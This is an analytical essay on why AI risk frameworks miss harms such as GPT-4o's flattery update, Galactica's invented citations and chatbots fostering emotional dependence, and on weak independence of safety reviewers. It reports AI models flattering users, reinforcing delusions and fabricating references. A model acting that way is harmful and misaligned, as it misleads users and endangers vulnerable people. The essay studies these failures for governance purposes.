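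Only three of the 30 entries are "covered", and two of those are for Galactica, the case that most resembles an ordinary faulty model. The EU entry for Galactica reflects the amount of computing used to train it, roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. That is about a thirtieth of the 10²⁵ at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

The NIST row also shows that listing a harm can have little effect. NIST had named overreliance and emotional entanglement nine months before the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI was not required to test for either, and its release review included no test for them.

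### Testing the causes of the misfit

The most common explanation for the poor fit is that the frameworks assess models, while the fault lies in an organisation or a relationship. This explains the board crisis and the departures well. Even if OpenAI's models had been flawless, Altman's directors would still have doubted what he told them, and the company would still have made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. It explains the other cases less well, because there was a faulty model to find, although people decided to release it. Without those faults, Galactica would have cited real papers, the GPT-4o update would not have praised the soggy cereal café, and most of the wellbeing lawsuits would have no basis.

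Another explanation is that validators have no true answer to compare with the model's. A bank eventually learns who defaulted, but nobody learns what a lonely user would have done without the chatbot. This doesn't explain Galactica's case, because validators could check whether a paper existed. It does limit tests of emotional conversations, where OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If each answer is either acceptable or not, and every clinician is right equally often and independently, then each is right about 82% to 87% of the time. One clinician's judgment is therefore too unreliable to confirm that a model has improved from 92% to 97%. Panels of several clinicians would be more reliable, so the limit is partly one of expense.

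Harm also depends on the audience. Scientists ridiculed Galactica for a weakness that most ChatGPT users tolerated two weeks later, and flattery that amuses one person can reinforce another's delusion. Existing frameworks can handle some of this. The 2011 bank guidance treats applying a sound model to the wrong customers as misuse, and NIST's "map" function starts with who will use a system. But a bank can refuse to score self-employed applicants, while ChatGPT is used by nearly everyone and OpenAI can't easily tell which users are becoming unwell.

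Slow harm is a problem mainly for frameworks that define risk by incidents. OpenAI's governance framework, like California's SB 53, defines risk by a single large incident, so it would miss deaths that come one at a time. This explanation applies to the wellbeing lawsuits and the gradual loss of safety staff, but not to Galactica or the GPT-4o update, both of which the public noticed within days.

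The explanation that covers the most cases is that the reviewers' independence was in doubt. Galactica's builders judged it ready themselves. OpenAI overrode its testers' unease about GPT-4o and, according to the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, overruled employees who wanted to contact the Canadian authorities. Safety researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over whom they could talk to. The directors who dismissed Altman were independent but had no leverage, so reviewers need influence as well as independence.

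Frontier frameworks depend on such reviewers but do little to protect them. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. Employees can request a summary of the test results and report breaches. The section on internal governance does not require a check on whether the review itself has become weaker. This issue came up in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the leaders of the three tracked areas all reported to its head of safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Either way, management could make the change without showing that the review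 was still as strong. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly calls Google's new governance section thin, and Google's decisions still rest on internal judgment.

### Scoring the GPT-4o update

Failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection, could in principle have flagged the update. Suppose OpenAI's engineers had listed five possible failures in April 2025. The scores here are illustrative, and a high detection score means existing controls would probably miss the failure.

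| Possible failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a malicious user | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Reveals one user's memories to another | 8 | 2 | 6 | 96 |
| Flatters users, if testing works | 7 | 4 | 3 | 84 |
| Gets worse at coding | 5 | 5 | 2 | 50 |
| Replies slowly or not at all | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| Flatters users, if testing doesn't work | 7 | 4 | 9 | 252 |

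Flattery ranks third of the five with a detection score of 3 and first, by a wide margin, with a score of 9. The same change would raise it from medium to high priority in the car industry's newer table, which replaced multiplication.

Either score would have looked reasonable at the time. An engineer could defend the 3 because experienced staff talked to every new version and thousands of real users tried it before release. Staff did notice something. The argument for the 9 is that no test measured flattery, and approval counted as success in the trial with real users. A control is supposed to stop the failure before it reaches customers, so a warning that nobody has to act on should get a poor detection score. In hindsight the 9 was right, but the people choosing the score would have been judging their own tests.

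The severity score has a similar weakness. Flattery might rate 2 for a typical user and 10 for someone losing touch with reality. If one user in 1,000 is losing touch with reality, the average is still about 2, and flattery scores 2 × 4 × 9 = 72 even with the pessimistic detection rating. Scored for the vulnerable user, it gets 360. The method can handle this if the team thinks to list the vulnerable user on a separate line.

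### Three objections to widening the frameworks

Many risk managers would place these harms under company-wide risk management, which covers everything that could stop an organisation from meeting its goals. COSO, the American body whose framework many large companies use, puts governance and culture first among the framework's five components. This approach largely fits the board crisis and the departures, since a release test should not have to assess whether directors trust the chief executive. It fits the GPT-4o update much less well, because OpenAI built, tested and released the update to hundreds of millions of people too quickly for a quarterly risk register to matter. A company-wide process is also only as independent as the executives it reports to, and in several of these cases those executives were part of the dispute.

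A more serious worry is that wider categories draw attention away from catastrophic risks. OpenAI gives this as its reason for the high bar, saying the most severe risks should receive attention in proportion to their size. Suppose a release has a one-in-100,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people. The expected toll is ten deaths, and a review that halves the chance saves five lives in expectation. If conversations with the same model would contribute to 20 deaths, and a test that takes little effort would prevent a quarter of them, the test also saves five. But someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000 would expect the same review to save 500 lives, and should want nearly all the effort to go to preventing catastrophe.

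The objection is weaker in practice because the two kinds of review rarely need the same people. Psychiatrists who write test conversations would not otherwise be studying pathogens, and automated tests cost little to run. Both reviews do depend on senior managers' time and willingness to delay a launch, which is a good reason to keep separate lists with separate staff. But this does not justify denying wellbeing tests the power to stop a release, especially as the habit at fault in April 2025, trusting good numbers over uneasy testers, would be far more dangerous in a review of cyberattack capabilities.

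The objection to managing reputation is the strongest of the three, because it can favour hiding a problem over fixing it. Suppose a problem has a 40% chance of becoming public and would then cost the company $500 million, an expected loss of $200 million. Fixing it costs $150 million and leaves the company $50 million better off. Strict exit agreements that cut the chance of exposure to 10% cost perhaps $5 million and reduce the expected loss by $150 million. A manager whose task is to minimise reputational risk should choose the agreements. OpenAI's old exit terms made exposure less likely, whether or not anyone intended that.

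Frameworks should therefore not protect reputation for its own sake, but they can still use it as information. The scientists who ridiculed Galactica gave its citations a better test in three days, unpaid, than Meta had run on the public demo. The objection does not apply to culture or wellbeing, provided that a company measures the harm to staff or users and not the publicity. The company will still be tempted to choose flattering measures, which is a reason to let outsiders do some of the measuring.

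### Tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance are the clearest attempt so far to bring wellbeing into a release review. In October 2025 OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance, along with mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI says the GPT-5.1 models released that November went through these tests.

OpenAI first wrote a guide that separates healthy use from emotional reliance, then collected difficult conversations in which earlier models had answered badly. The model being tested writes the next answer, and another language model checks whether that answer breaks OpenAI's policy. OpenAI reported that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed 50.7% of the emotional-reliance cases and the October version passed 97.6%. On delusions, psychosis and mania, the pass rate rose from 27.3% to 92.6%.

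These are large gains, but OpenAI had improved the model against the same written standard that the grader applied. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable answers on emotional reliance than with GPT-4o, whereas the automated failure rate fell by about 95%. The two comparisons used different older models and probably different conversations, so the figures need not match, but the gap suggests that clinicians may object to answers that the automated grader passes. OpenAI also did not say what score would have stopped the release.

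A deeper limit is that the test grades the model's answers and doesn't measure whether a person comes to rely on it emotionally. In the British trial of warmer and colder chatbots, warmth increased attachment through ordinary friendly conversation, most of which no policy would forbid. A model could pass every case in OpenAI's test and still become the only confidant of someone who talks to it all night. The test reveals least about teenagers who talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break, who make up fewer than 2% of its teenage users according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

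OpenAI has since tried several extensions. One replays past ChatGPT conversations and has the new model write the last answer, which estimates how often problems would occur in ordinary use. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that answers breaking the mental-health policy would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. At a billion answers a day, 0.02% would still be 200,000. The method improves on hand-picked hard cases, but because it replaces only the last answer, it can't show where the new model would have led the conversation. Emotional reliance is not among the eight categories in the card's main table of difficult prompts. It reappeared in September in OpenAI's tests for users under 18, where GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor.

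Longer simulations come closer to testing for slow harm. By October 2026, OpenAI's reviews included one in which a second model plays a distressed user over many turns (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)). OpenAI says its newer models followed its policies in roughly 99% of answers in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model (Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*). At that rate, if failures were independent, about 63% of conversations with 100 answers would contain at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster, so fewer conversations would contain any, but those would contain several. OpenAI has also tested a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, which addresses slow harm more directly than any test of single answers.

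Outside tests partly support the company. Digital Trends cites a study by researchers in New York and London that found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and one by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce in which GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to encourage unhealthy dependence. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) is far more critical. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. They found that the new version missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals it should have made, and still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. OpenAI replied that the testing did not "accurately reflect" its safeguards, because parental alerts can take hours to become active. That delay may explain some of the missing alerts, but not the missed referrals or the friendliness, which don't depend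 on a parent's account. A company that reports only how much a model has improved on its predecessor leaves out whether it still falls short of an outsider's standard.

Google DeepMind's method for studying manipulation could fill part of the gap, because it measures effects on people as well as model outputs. Researchers would record volunteers' loneliness and contact with friends, randomly assign them to the old or the new model, and repeat the measurements after a month. This is too slow for every update but feasible for major releases, and a change to the model's personality could count as a major release.

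An easier extension would cover reviewers' influence. Just as banks study the cases where staff overrode a model, an AI company could study the cases where managers overrode a reviewer. Suppose that in a year it released 40 updates despite a tester's objection and later had to correct 12 of them (30%), compared with 5 of the 160 updates that nobody objected to (3%). That difference would show that the testers' objections were worth a delay. If the two rates were about the same, managers would have good evidence for overruling testers. The company would not need a new category of risk or agreement about what emotional harm is, but it would have to write down each objection before it knew who was right.
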